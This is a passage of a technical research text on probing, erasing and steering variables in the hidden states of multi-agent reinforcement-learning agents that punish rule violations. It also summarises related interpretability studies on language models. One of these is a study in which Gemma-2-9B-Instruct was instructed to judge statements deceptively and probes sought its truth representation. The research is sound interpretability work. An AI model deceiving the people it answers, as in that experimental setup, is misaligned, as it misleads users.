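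Shuffling the labels reveals the problem only if the experimenter shuffles them among whole encounters. If each frame gets its own random label, nearly identical states will have opposite labels. No linear probe can fit these, so the control score will be low and the real score will look impressive by comparison. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this mistake by giving a word the same random tag every time it appears.

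Splitting the data by episode protects against this only if the test set holds enough encounters. With 15 violations and 15 non-violations in the test set, the 95% margin of error around a balanced accuracy of 50% is about 18 percentage points, so a score of 65% could easily be luck. Splitting each episode by time is not a safe substitute. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues trained decoders on the first 75% of every episode and tested them on the rest. That is defensible for decoding a foraging agent's position, which keeps changing, but the label "has eaten a forbidden berry" stays at 1 from the first violation until the episode ends, so a probe could score well by recognising the episode.

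### Information that an auxiliary loss installed

Training objectives other than reward often help shape an agent's hidden state. The Classifier Norm Model, like the taboo-berry agents, also minimised a contrastive predictive loss. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) added this loss to agents in five three-dimensional games and significantly improved performance in four. The resulting representation encodes a distribution over the agent's future observations and may include facts about other players.

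In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, the loss trains the network to use the LSTM's output at one moment to pick out the LSTM's input a given number of steps later from among the inputs at other moments in the batch. A batch contains 16 segments of 100 steps, which leaves 80 × 16 = 1,280 candidates at the longest range, 20 steps. If a grey free-rider is near A now and likely to be in view 20 steps later, keeping track of it helps to identify the right candidate, so the LSTM could learn to do this even if A never fired its beam. This loss has a weight of 10 in the training objective, against 0.5 for the value-estimate loss, although the weights alone do not show how strongly each loss shaped the network.

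*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* shows how much a probe's accuracy can depend on an extra training objective. The paper trained its foraging agent to output its current position as well as to earn reward, and decoders could recover the agent's position up to 50–100 steps into the past and future. Without the position objective, the decoders did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced a position code that they could find.

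An agent may use information even if an auxiliary loss put it there. Foragers trained without the position objective also did worse in large arenas, so the position code probably helped with navigation. The control is to train the same agents without the auxiliary loss and probe them again. If they still learn to punish and the probe still succeeds, reward was enough to produce the information. If they punish less, the experimenter should compare checkpoints at which the two kinds of agent enforce the rule equally well.

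### Habits of particular players

The agents in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* show how well a player's identity alone can predict its behaviour. One agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes, and the other two each went to a favourite landmark about three-quarters of the time.

Habitual offenders create the same problem for a violation probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has 1,000 encounters. In 100 of them, the other player is a habitual offender, who has broken the rule in 60. Other players have broken it in 18 of the remaining 900. A probe that detects only the habitual offender, perhaps from the way that player moves, would label all 100 of those encounters as violations and the other 900 as non-violations. It would be right about 60 of the 78 violations and 882 of the 922 non-violations, a balanced accuracy of 86%, without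 any information about whether the player had broken the rule in a given encounter.

The experimenter can calculate this identity baseline from the game's records and require the probe to beat it. Testing the probe on unfamiliar violators is stricter, provided that A still punishes them. The experimenter has to confirm that A does, because Matiisen and colleagues' agents often failed alongside unfamiliar partners with fixed goals. The agent with the strongest habit succeeded in 78% of episodes when its favourite landmark was free, and in at most 5% when only a different landmark was free.

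### Why a probe can miss a variable

According to Barez and colleagues, it is inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a network does not encode a property. The network may encode the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read. When Nadaf passed each layer's activations straight to the model's own output layer, the answer seemed to be missing in ten combinations of task and model. Nonlinear probes recovered it in five of them. In one version of Gemma-2-9B, the first letter of a word was among the top ten guesses 8% of the time with the output layer and 91% of the time with the nonlinear probe, whose control scored 35%.

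Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder in the study. Three of them involve the colour task, where the control scored at least 88%. Even a perfect probe could not have exceeded a selectivity of 0.12 on that task, so these three results are better read as inconclusive than as evidence that the information is missing. An experimenter who tries a nonlinear violation probe after a linear one fails should first check that the nonlinear probe's control accuracy is low enough for the violation probe to score clearly higher.

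The probe may also be on the wrong layer. Nadaf's nonlinear probes worked best for country capitals at layer 2 of 32 in one model, and for first letters at layer 38 of 42 in another. A study that probed only the middle layers might have missed both. The taboo-berry agent has few layers, but its LSTM's cell state can hold information about a violation that the output doesn't yet show.

Timing matters for a similar reason. A probe may be applied before the information arrives or after it has faded, and other activity may mask the information even at the right moment. Reddy's networks received four new bits at each step, and a linear decoder was used to recover them from the change in the hidden state. For the LSTM, the decoder got all four right 80.4% of the time. Reddy then ran each saved state forward with all 16 possible inputs, calculated the average change, and subtracted it. Accuracy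 rose to 100%, although what remained was only about 6% of the original change, measured by squared size. The information had been fully present, but larger changes that varied from state to state had obscured it.

A foraging agent's hidden state also changes constantly as the agent turns, walks and eats. The taboo-berry game allows a correction like Reddy's. The experimenter copies a saved episode just before B eats, then lets B eat a forbidden berry in one copy and a permitted one in the other. Subtracting A's hidden state in one copy from its hidden state in the other removes whatever the two have in common. If a probe detects the violation only in these differences, A's state does carry information about the event, but the probe is using a comparison that A can't make, because A never sees the other copy.

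The best way to judge a low score is to compare it with the scores of the positive-control agents, whose LSTMs receive an explicit violation bit. This comparison is fair as long as the experimenter probes both sets of agents with the same amount of data and at the same delays.

### What each control permits

None of these controls can show that A uses the decoded information when it punishes.

| Control | Informative result | Conclusion it permits |
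|---|---|---|
| Probe on current and recent observations | The hidden state scores no higher | The network may only be passing on what it sees |
| Same network with its initial weights, fed the same observations | The trained network scores higher | Training made the information easier to read |
| Populations trained without the rule in question | Populations with the rule score higher | Learning under the rule contributed, beyond learning to forage |
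| Random pairs of berry types in place of the forbidden pair | The forbidden pair scores highest, but not in populations without rules | The hidden state sets the forbidden berries apart, and the probe did not merely learn a list |
| Labels shuffled among whole encounters | The real labels score higher on new episodes | The score does not come from fitting a small number of events |
| Same agents trained without the auxiliary loss | They still enforce, and the probe still succeeds | Reward was enough to produce the information |
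| Prediction from player identity alone | The probe scores higher, including on unfamiliar violators | The probe detects more than who usually offends |
| Agents with a built-in violation bit | The probe finds the bit | A low score on ordinary agents is evidence against a similar variable at that layer and delay |

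## Removing the decoded variable

To test whether agent A uses the information a probe has decoded, an experimenter can delete that information while A plays and check whether only A's enforcement gets worse. Researchers call this *ablation*.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) ran such tests on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A probe of BERT's activations could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information did not harm BERT's word predictions, which were 94.0% accurate before and 94.2% after. Deleting part-of-speech information cut their accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deleting the property affected BERT's predictions.

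### Moving a state to the probe's boundary

The simplest deletion moves each hidden state *h* to the nearest point at which the probe is undecided:

*h*′ = *h* − (logit/‖*w*‖²) *w*

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The toy probe from earlier has weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5, and it gives the state (1.0, 0.4) a logit of 1.1. Since ‖*w*‖² is 5, the formula subtracts 0.22 × (2, −1). The new state is (0.56, 0.62), and its logit is 1.12 − 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.

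Suppose A's score for firing is a weighted sum of the same two numbers. With weights (1, 2), the score is 1.8 both before and after the deletion, because moving along (2, −1) cannot change it. The variable is decodable, but the firing score does not use it. With weights (1, 1), the score falls from 1.4 to 1.18, so the deletion affects the action.

When violations are rare, moving every player to the probe's boundary is a poor way to remove the variable. Suppose 10% of players are violators with a logit of 3, and the rest have a logit of −3. Moving everyone to 0 makes the two groups indistinguishable to the probe, but it also raises the innocent players' logits by 3, and A may start firing at some of them. Moving everyone to the average logit, −2.4, also makes the groups indistinguishable but raises the innocent players' logits by only 0.6.

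### Why one direction is seldom enough

The verdict on the firing score with weights (1, 2) holds only if the probe's direction captures all the state's information about violations. Suppose the hidden states average (1.0, 0.4) when A faces a violator and (0.2, 0.4) when it faces anyone else. Only the first number differs on average, but the probe also gives the second a weight, because the two fluctuate together and subtracting half of the second from the first cancels some of the noise. Deleting the probe's direction changes the averages to (0.56, 0.62) and (0.4, 0.3), which still differ, so a new probe could separate the groups. The firing score still averages 1.8 for violators and 1.0 for everyone else, as before, so the deletion failed to reveal that the score distinguishes violators from others.

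*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) dealt with leftover information by repeating the deletion. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the part of every state that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains, continuing until no linear classifier beats guessing. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

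The number of rounds needed depends on the network and the variable. *Reason to Rote* (2025) never needed more than three in its experiments on memorisation in language models. Using many rounds is a drawback because each one also deletes whatever else the network stores along the same direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed that the method can damage useful information unrelated to the target. Running 35 rounds on the taboo-berry agent's 128 LSTM outputs would delete more than a quarter of the dimensions.

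*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula. The paper proves that no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when the average state is the same for every class. It then derives the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal. For a label with two values, the formula reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − [*w*·(*h* − μ)/(*w*·*d*)] *d*

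where μ is the average of all states, *d* is the difference between the two class averages, and *w* is *d* multiplied by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix. The formula measures the variable along *w*, much as a good probe would, but moves the state along *d*.

In the toy example, *d* is (0.8, 0) and *w* is proportional to (2, −1). If both groups are equally common, μ is (0.6, 0.4). The violators' average moves from (1.0, 0.4) to μ, and so does the other group's average. The firing score with weights (1, 2) now averages 1.4 for both groups, so this deletion does expose the score's dependence on violations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the hidden units have zero mean, equal variance and no correlation. An LSTM's units will rarely meet those conditions.

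The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. On BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and still left parts of speech decodable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6, and LEACE had its largest at layer 11.

LEACE's guarantee has gaps that matter for an agent. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank cases correctly when the class averages are equal. Suppose, after erasure, a score is 0 for every innocent player, 1 for 90% of violators and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, but an agent that fires whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would hit 90% of violators and no innocent players.

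Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can also still differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from which gender can't be predicted overall but can be predicted among nurses. An experimenter should therefore fit the eraser on sanctioning opportunities, since enforcement happens there, and then test new probes separately on near and distant players.

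The mark and the violation occur together in ordinary play of the taboo-berry game, so an eraser fitted on that play would remove A's representations of both. If A then stopped enforcing the rule, the experimenter would learn only that A had used one or the other. The experimenter should therefore fit the eraser on the staged scenes that separate the two.

### Removal from an agent that keeps observing

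BERT processes a sentence once, but a game agent receives a new observation at every step. If B still carries the mark, A's network reads it again and rebuilds whatever the experimenter deleted. Suppose that a memory *s* keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and takes the rest from the current image:

*s*ₜ = 0.9 *s*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1 *c*

where *c* is 1 while the mark is visible. If *s* has settled at 1 and the experimenter sets it to 0, it is back at 1 − 0.9ᵏ after *k* steps. That is 10% after one step, 65% after ten and 90% after 22. An experimenter who deletes the variable once and then counts strikes over the next 50 steps is mostly observing an agent that has the variable again.

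When the mark is hidden, the agent has nothing from which to rebuild this memory. If a probe detects the violation again a few steps later, the information must have survived elsewhere in the hidden state, perhaps in a nonlinear form that the eraser missed.

Trained networks also tend to undo disturbances in general. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the hidden states of agents that had settled into a routine in a maze or a video game. In most tasks, the states soon returned to their previous path. Recovery took much longer in two games with moving opponents or prey, where the agent must keep reacting to things it does not control. The taboo-berry game, which has seven other players, may be closer to these two games.

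The alternative is to delete the variable at every step. The experimenter must then decide whether to delete it from the LSTM's cell state or from its output.

| Removal | What A loses | What can restore or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM output, once | The variable's influence on one action | The intact cell state, at the next step |
| From the copy of the output that the action layer reads, at every step | Its influence on every action | Nothing linear, if the erasure is complete |
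| From the cell state, once | The stored memory | The mark, if it is still visible |
| From the cell state, at every step | Any lasting memory | The output gate, which also responds to the current image |

Removing the variable from only the action layer's copy most directly tests whether the variable affects A's choices. This leaves the memory untouched, so the hidden states stay closer to those of normal play. Removing the variable from the cell state tests whether A's enforcement relies on remembering, and the experimenter should hide the mark for that test.

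Repeated deletion from the cell state also makes the original eraser out of date, because each deletion changes the states that follow and the averages measured in normal play no longer apply. *LEACE* handles the same problem between the layers of a language model by fitting an eraser on the first layer, applying it, passing the edited activations on and then fitting the next eraser. For a recurrent agent, the experimenter can let A play with the eraser running, record the new states, refit the eraser and repeat until newly trained probes can no longer decode the variable.

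### Random directions and general damage

Deleting almost anything from a network can make it perform worse, so a drop in performance may not be specific to the deleted variable. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks for this. If the effect is specific, performance should fall further than when the experimenter deletes an equal amount of random information, and it should recover when the experimenter supplies the deleted information explicitly.

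Elazar and colleagues' results on grammatical relations show why a comparison with random deletion is necessary. Their method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from the number of dimensions removed. When they gave BERT the correct grammatical labels and retrained its final layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had destroyed other information too.

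In an enforcement study, the experimenter could add a violation bit to A's cleaned output and retrain the action layer. This would show whether the rest of the network still works, but not that the original agent used the variable, because the retrained layer could learn to enforce from the new bit alone.

Random directions deleted as a control should match the deleted violation directions in both number and variance. Hidden states often vary along far fewer directions than the network has units. A common measure of how many is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*th principal component. If A's 128 outputs vary equally along five directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 5. A violation direction among those five carries 20% of the total variance, but a random direction in the full 128-dimensional space carries only 0.8% on average. Deleting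 the violation direction would probably do more damage than deleting a random one, even if A didn't use the information about violations.

Drawing the random directions from within the five active dimensions fixes the variance problem but creates another. The squared cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions averages 1/*n*. This overlap is below 1% in 128 dimensions but 20% in five, where a set of three random directions contains 60% of the violation direction on average. If deleting them also disrupts enforcement, it may be because the deletion removed much of the violation variable. The same applies to every other variable in such a small space, so it is hard to delete one variable without affecting others.

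The experimenter can draw control directions that match the violation direction in variance but are orthogonal to it, though only four independent ones exist in five dimensions. The experimenter can also erase a different, equally decodable fact, such as the position of the nearest permitted berry. Erasing the berry's position should impair foraging but not enforcement, while erasing the violation should impair enforcement but not foraging.

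A damaged agent may also punish less because it gets lost or misses its shots. Experimenters can check for this by measuring how quickly A reaches a berry in a room without other players, what share of its shots hit anyone, and how much its action probabilities change when nobody is in view. They should report these figures alongside the strike rates on violators and non-violators.

### Three results from 2026

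Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, decoded rule violations from a neural network's internal states, but removing the decoded variable made little difference. The network has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, a slowly changing "high-level" one and a faster "low-level" one. It learned from correct solutions, not from reward. In Sudoku, a violation is a digit that appears twice in a row, column or box. Linear probes on the high-level state detected violations in the network's current answer with about 74% accuracy at the first step and 88% at the last.

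Deleting the directions the probes had found changed the answers little, and no more than deleting the same number of random directions. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct squares by 19.3 percentage points, from 81.8%. The network therefore needed that state, but the probes had not found the part it used.

However, the deletion removed only the probes' own directions, without LEACE or further rounds of deletion. Probes trained for the same violation from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, so deleting one probe's direction leaves about 70% of the length of another's. Much of the information may therefore have survived. The result is good evidence against relying on a single probe's direction, but weaker evidence that the network ignored violations.

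Li, Wu and colleagues obtained the opposite result with agents trained by reward-based search in mazes. The agents saw only the nine squares around them and kept their memory when they returned to the start. An agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on an efficient route when it began with an empty memory, but only about 50 when it began with a hidden state saved from an agent that had already settled.

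The researchers identified the dimensions of the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agents' routes. When they randomised only these dimensions in the saved state, convergence time returned to about 250 steps. In a demanding control, they kept these dimensions and randomised all the others, and convergence time stayed at about 50 steps. One intervention at the start of the episode was enough, probably because the agent could not see the maze's layout and had to explore to recover what it had lost. In the taboo-berry game, by contrast, the mark would restore the information within a few steps.

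These dimensions describe the agent's own plan, though, so their counterpart in an enforcer would represent an upcoming strike, not a violation. The experiment is most useful for showing that researchers can find and disrupt a small, behaviourally important part of a recurrent agent's memory.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively. A probe direction in its activations separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and deleting that direction changed the model's answer in 18.1% of cases. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each.

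| Features deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 high in both rankings | 13% |
| 54 high in both rankings | 27% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The probe-only features moved the probe's output about five times as far as the shared features did, but had less effect on the model's answers. The random features are a weak control, because most features in a sparse list are inactive on any given input and deleting them removes almost nothing. The 16 features most aligned with the probe are a more convincing control. Deleting them removed 13.9% of the activations' length, against 5.7% for the 16 shared features, but changed only about half as many answers. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features.

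The model always answered "true" or "false" in these tests, so the deletions had not made it incoherent. But in one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from true to false. Deleting a feature sets it to zero rather than to its average, which can push all answers the same way. An enforcer with features deleted this way might fire less at everyone, which would not show that it could no longer pick out violators.

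### Why a null result does not prove disuse

If A keeps enforcing after the deletion, it may have a second copy of the information. Suppose A fires when either the current image or its memory indicates a violation. If both do, A stops firing only when both signals are deleted. A nonlinear trace can also serve as a second copy if the network processes it further before acting. In the taboo-berry agent, this is more of a concern for the cell state than for the output, because the action layer reads the output linearly.

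The network may also have used the variable before the point of deletion. Elazar and colleagues suggest this is why BERT did not need phrase boundaries in its final layer. By the time a violation is decodable from A's output, earlier steps may already have turned it into a plan to chase B, and deleting the variable would leave that plan intact. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, found a similar dependence on timing in image-recognition networks. An object's location was decodable at all four time steps, but altering the location signal that the network fed back to its input affected recognition only at the last two. Deletion should therefore start before B commits the violation and continue until A has had time to respond.

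Removing a variable can have a real effect that an insensitive measure misses. When Rodrigues and Kang set the high-level state to zero throughout a maze task, the share of mazes with a valid route fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the share of correct squares fell by less than one point. Most squares were walls and open floor, which the network only had to copy. Total shots fired could miss an effect in the same way if most shots have nothing to do with violations.

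Deletion can also be too mild a test. In the same maze task, zeroing the low-level state at any one step never lowered the share of valid routes by more than 4.5 points, but replacing it with the state from a different maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points. The network could apparently compensate for missing information far better than for false information.

The positive-control agents help show which of these explanations is plausible. The experimenter should first confirm that these agents rely on their built-in violation bit by switching it off at the input and checking that enforcement drops. If erasing the decoded variable from their hidden states also reduces enforcement, the method can disable a variable of that kind, and a null result on ordinary agents becomes informative. If the control agents keep punishing violators after the erasure, the erasure has failed, and a null result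 on ordinary agents is not evidence about what they use.

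## Adding or swapping the variable

Deleting a variable shows whether agent A needs it to enforce the rule. An experimenter can also change A's hidden state so that it represents an innocent player as a violator. If the variable drives punishment, A should then punish that player. General damage to the network is unlikely to make A target one specific player, so a positive result can be more convincing than a drop in enforcement after deletion. But some changes to the hidden state make A attack for reasons unrelated to violations.

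### Two ways to change a hidden state

Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the state:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is the direction and α sets the strength; a negative α lowers the variable. The direction may come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average states for violators and innocent players.

An interchange intervention copies a value from another situation. Let *h*ᵢ be A's state when it faces an innocent player, *h*ᵥ its state when it faces a violator, and *v* a direction of length 1. The swapped state is

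*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + [*v*·(*h*ᵥ − *h*ᵢ)] *v*

The bracket measures how far apart the two states are along *v*. The new state has the violator's value along *v* and keeps the innocent player's values in every direction perpendicular to *v*. Copying several mutually perpendicular directions requires one such term for each, and copying a full set of them replaces the whole state.

In the toy example used for deletion, the state averages (0.2, 0.4) for innocent players and (1.0, 0.4) for violators. The probe, with weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5, gives these averages logits of −0.5 and 1.1. A swap along the probe's direction adds 0.32 × (2, −1) to the innocent state, which produces (0.84, 0.08) and a logit of 1.1, matching the violators' average. Steering with α = 0.32 has the same effect on this state, but α = 1 produces (2.2, −0.6) and a logit of 4.5, far above that average. A swap cannot overshoot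 like this because it copies a value that the network produced, but it can still combine that value with others that never occur with it in ordinary play.

The choice of direction matters as much as it did for deletion. Swapping along the probe's direction leaves the firing score with weights (1, 2) at the innocent average of 1.0, but swapping along the difference between the averages raises it to the violators' average of 1.8.

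### Giving A the memory of a violation

In the taboo-berry game, the experimenter can again use two copies of a saved episode. B eats a permitted berry in one and a forbidden berry in the other, and the experimenter hides B's mark from A in both. If all the players then make the same moves, A sees the same image in both copies a few steps later, and only A's memory differs between them.

The experimenter should first swap the whole memory, both the LSTM's cell state and the output it carries into the next step. Because the images match, A then acts with exactly the probabilities it would have had in the other copy. If the memory from the copy in which B broke the rule does not make A more likely to approach or fire at B, then A's memory of the act does not influence its choice at that moment, and no single direction within that memory can explain why A punishes B. Ordinary taboo-berry agents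 may well give this result, since they trained with the mark visible.

If the whole swap changes A's behaviour, the next step is to swap only the violation direction. Copying the violator's value into the innocent episode should make A pursue B, and copying the innocent value into the violator's episode should make A leave B alone. A third swap, used as a control, takes the value from another episode in which B ate a permitted berry and should change almost nothing.

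The timing of these swaps depends on the memory. They should come after B has eaten but before A has committed to chasing or ignoring B. A single change may also fade, just as a single deletion can be undone within a few steps. Repeating the change at every step prevents this but pushes the network further from its ordinary states.

Testing agents that respond to the mark requires a different swap, made in the layers before the LSTM, between two images that differ only in B's colour. This swap can show how the mark leads to a strike, but not that A represents the act that caused the mark.

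### Redirecting a maze agent and a puzzle agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of both techniques. It studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, and when it was elsewhere the network sometimes still headed for that corner. The researchers inspected 128 channels about halfway through the network, each holding a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

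They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes, and looked at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The most likely action there changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's position, so only the difference between the two figures is evidence that they represent that position.

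The same researchers built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A second vector, for the top-right corner, had an effect only when added. The researchers do not explain the asymmetry, but a network that already sees the cheese may respond little to more of the same signal. Because adding and subtracting can have different effects, there is reason to test an enforcer both by raising the violation variable for innocent players and by lowering it for violators, and to report the two results separately.

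Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. A "violation vector" made from scenes with and without the mark could work the same way. Subtracting it would make A overlook the mark, which the experimenter could also do by recolouring one pixel. A vector for the act itself has to come from scenes that differ in what B ate but look alike after B has eaten.

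Setting just one of the maze network's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the edits missed.

The 2025 study of the Sokoban agent, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered the agent using directions found by probes. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by either of two routes. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets and the agent could push the fourth along either of two routes. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route.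 They also added the vector for a direction of movement at the start of the long route, until the agent had passed that point. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a baseline, the researchers used vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over five probes, with the standard deviation.

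| What the intervention redirects | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Trained | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| The agent | Random | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| A box | Trained | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| A box | Random | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely. Their five success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one rate must have exceeded two-thirds, meaning that vector redirected the agent in most levels. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so any disturbance that puts the agent off the short one will tend to send it down the other.

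The small spread of the trained probes does not make up for this, because five probes trained on the same data probably converge on nearly the same vector. The comparison is therefore closer to one trained vector against five random ones, and a vector with no special role would beat all five by chance one time in six. The box interventions at layer 3 stand out from their baseline, but elsewhere the gap is less than two baseline standard deviations. A study of enforcement should use many more random directions, perhaps 99, and report where the violation direction ranks among them.

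Other evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. In the examples they show, probes decoded a new route from the agent's memory after the intervention, which suggests that the agent had formed a different plan. Across versions of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes decoded better also gained more from extra time to compute before moving. An experimenter could similarly check whether a violation variable appears at the stage of training when agents start to punish.

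Designers can make interventions easier by building the variables into the policy. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained concept-bottleneck policies, which base an agent's decisions on estimates of concepts that people can understand. An experimenter can overwrite one of these estimates and measure the effect on the agents' rewards. In cooperative tasks, the drop in performance showed which teams were coordinating and which agents were acting independently. In Clean Up, interventions showed a strong two-way relationship between an agent's estimate of where the nearest pollution was and its estimate of which way another agent was facing. This method could provide another positive control for enforcement if one of the concepts were "this player has broken the rule", but it could not show that an ordinary agent would form that concept from reward alone.

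### When steering only pulls the trigger

Much of a violation probe's accuracy may come from predicting A's upcoming strikes, because A strikes most of the violators it meets in ordinary play. Adding such a probe's direction to A's internal state can make A fire without changing what A represents about the player in front of it.

In the taboo-berry agent this is unavoidable at the LSTM's output. The score for firing is *u*·*h* plus a constant, where *u* lists the weights of the action layer. After steering, it is

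*u*·(*h* + α*d*) = *u*·*h* + α(*u*·*d*)

The extra term is the same whether A faces a violator, an innocent player or an empty patch of grass, so steering at this point adds a fixed amount to the firing score, whatever the direction is supposed to represent.

The results can still look selective. Suppose that steering raises the firing score by 3 and leaves the other actions' scores unchanged. This multiplies the odds of firing by e³, or about 20. A probability of 1% for an innocent player rises to 17%, while a probability of 50% for a violator rises to 95%. The violator's probability rises by 45 percentage points and the innocent player's by 16, although steering added the same amount to the firing score in both cases.

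One remedy is to subtract from *d* its component along *u*, so that the intervention doesn't change the current firing score. Any effect must then come through other actions, such as turning towards B, or through the LSTM's later steps. Another remedy is to intervene earlier, in the cell state or in the layers before the LSTM, and to test the agent in scenes where a belief about B and a tendency to fire would lead to different behaviour.

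| Scene in which the experimenter raises the variable | If it stands for B's violation and drives punishing | If it only raises the firing score |
|---|---|---|
| B is within range | A fires at B | A fires at B |
| B is visible but out of range | A approaches and aims before firing | A fires from where it stands |
| A berry lies nearer than B | A gives up the berry to pursue B | A goes on foraging and fires at odd moments |
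| Nobody is in view | A may look for B but has no reason to fire | A fires at nothing |

The first scene is the easiest to set up, but it is the only one that cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Steering may also work where a probe detects nothing, as the title of Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggests.

### Directions that create their own effect

Interchange interventions can mislead in a subtler way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that takes a number *x*, sets three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

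Now swap from an input *x*′ into an input *x* along the sum of the first two units, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units become

((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

and the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′. If *x* is 1 and *x*′ is 5, the units are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, exactly as if the experimenter had swapped the third unit. The difference between the two inputs shows up in the disconnected first unit. The swap spreads that difference along *v*, which activates the dormant second unit, and the second unit changes the output.

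An enforcer could contain the same arrangement. Suppose the first unit records whether A saw B eat a forbidden berry, the third responds to B's mark, and the output is A's score for firing. In ordinary play, the first and third units are both 1 for a violator and 0 for an innocent player. A swap along *v* would make A fire at an innocent player, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that A punishes because it remembers the act, when it punishes only because of the mark.

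Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. Both split *v* into a null-space part, which the next layer's weights ignore, and a row-space part, which is the remainder. The first check repeats the swap along the row-space part alone. If the effect disappears, the original result depended on the null-space part. An effect that stays about the same is evidence against an illusion. The second check compares how much each part varies between examples. An illusory direction varies mostly in its null-space part.

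Such illusions could easily arise in the taboo-berry agent because its action layer and value estimate ignore most of the space of 128 LSTM outputs. They use only one direction per action and one for the value. The ignored directions can still affect later steps, because the LSTM feeds its output back into its own gates. The experimenter should therefore follow A's behaviour for several steps before treating a direction as inert.

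The researchers applied the first check to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences about two people with the name that had appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output in the desired way. In one internal layer, swapping along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Swapping along only the row-space part of that direction reduced it by 13.5%, and swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened it. In the residual stream, swapping along a learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and the row-space part alone still reduced it by 127.5%.

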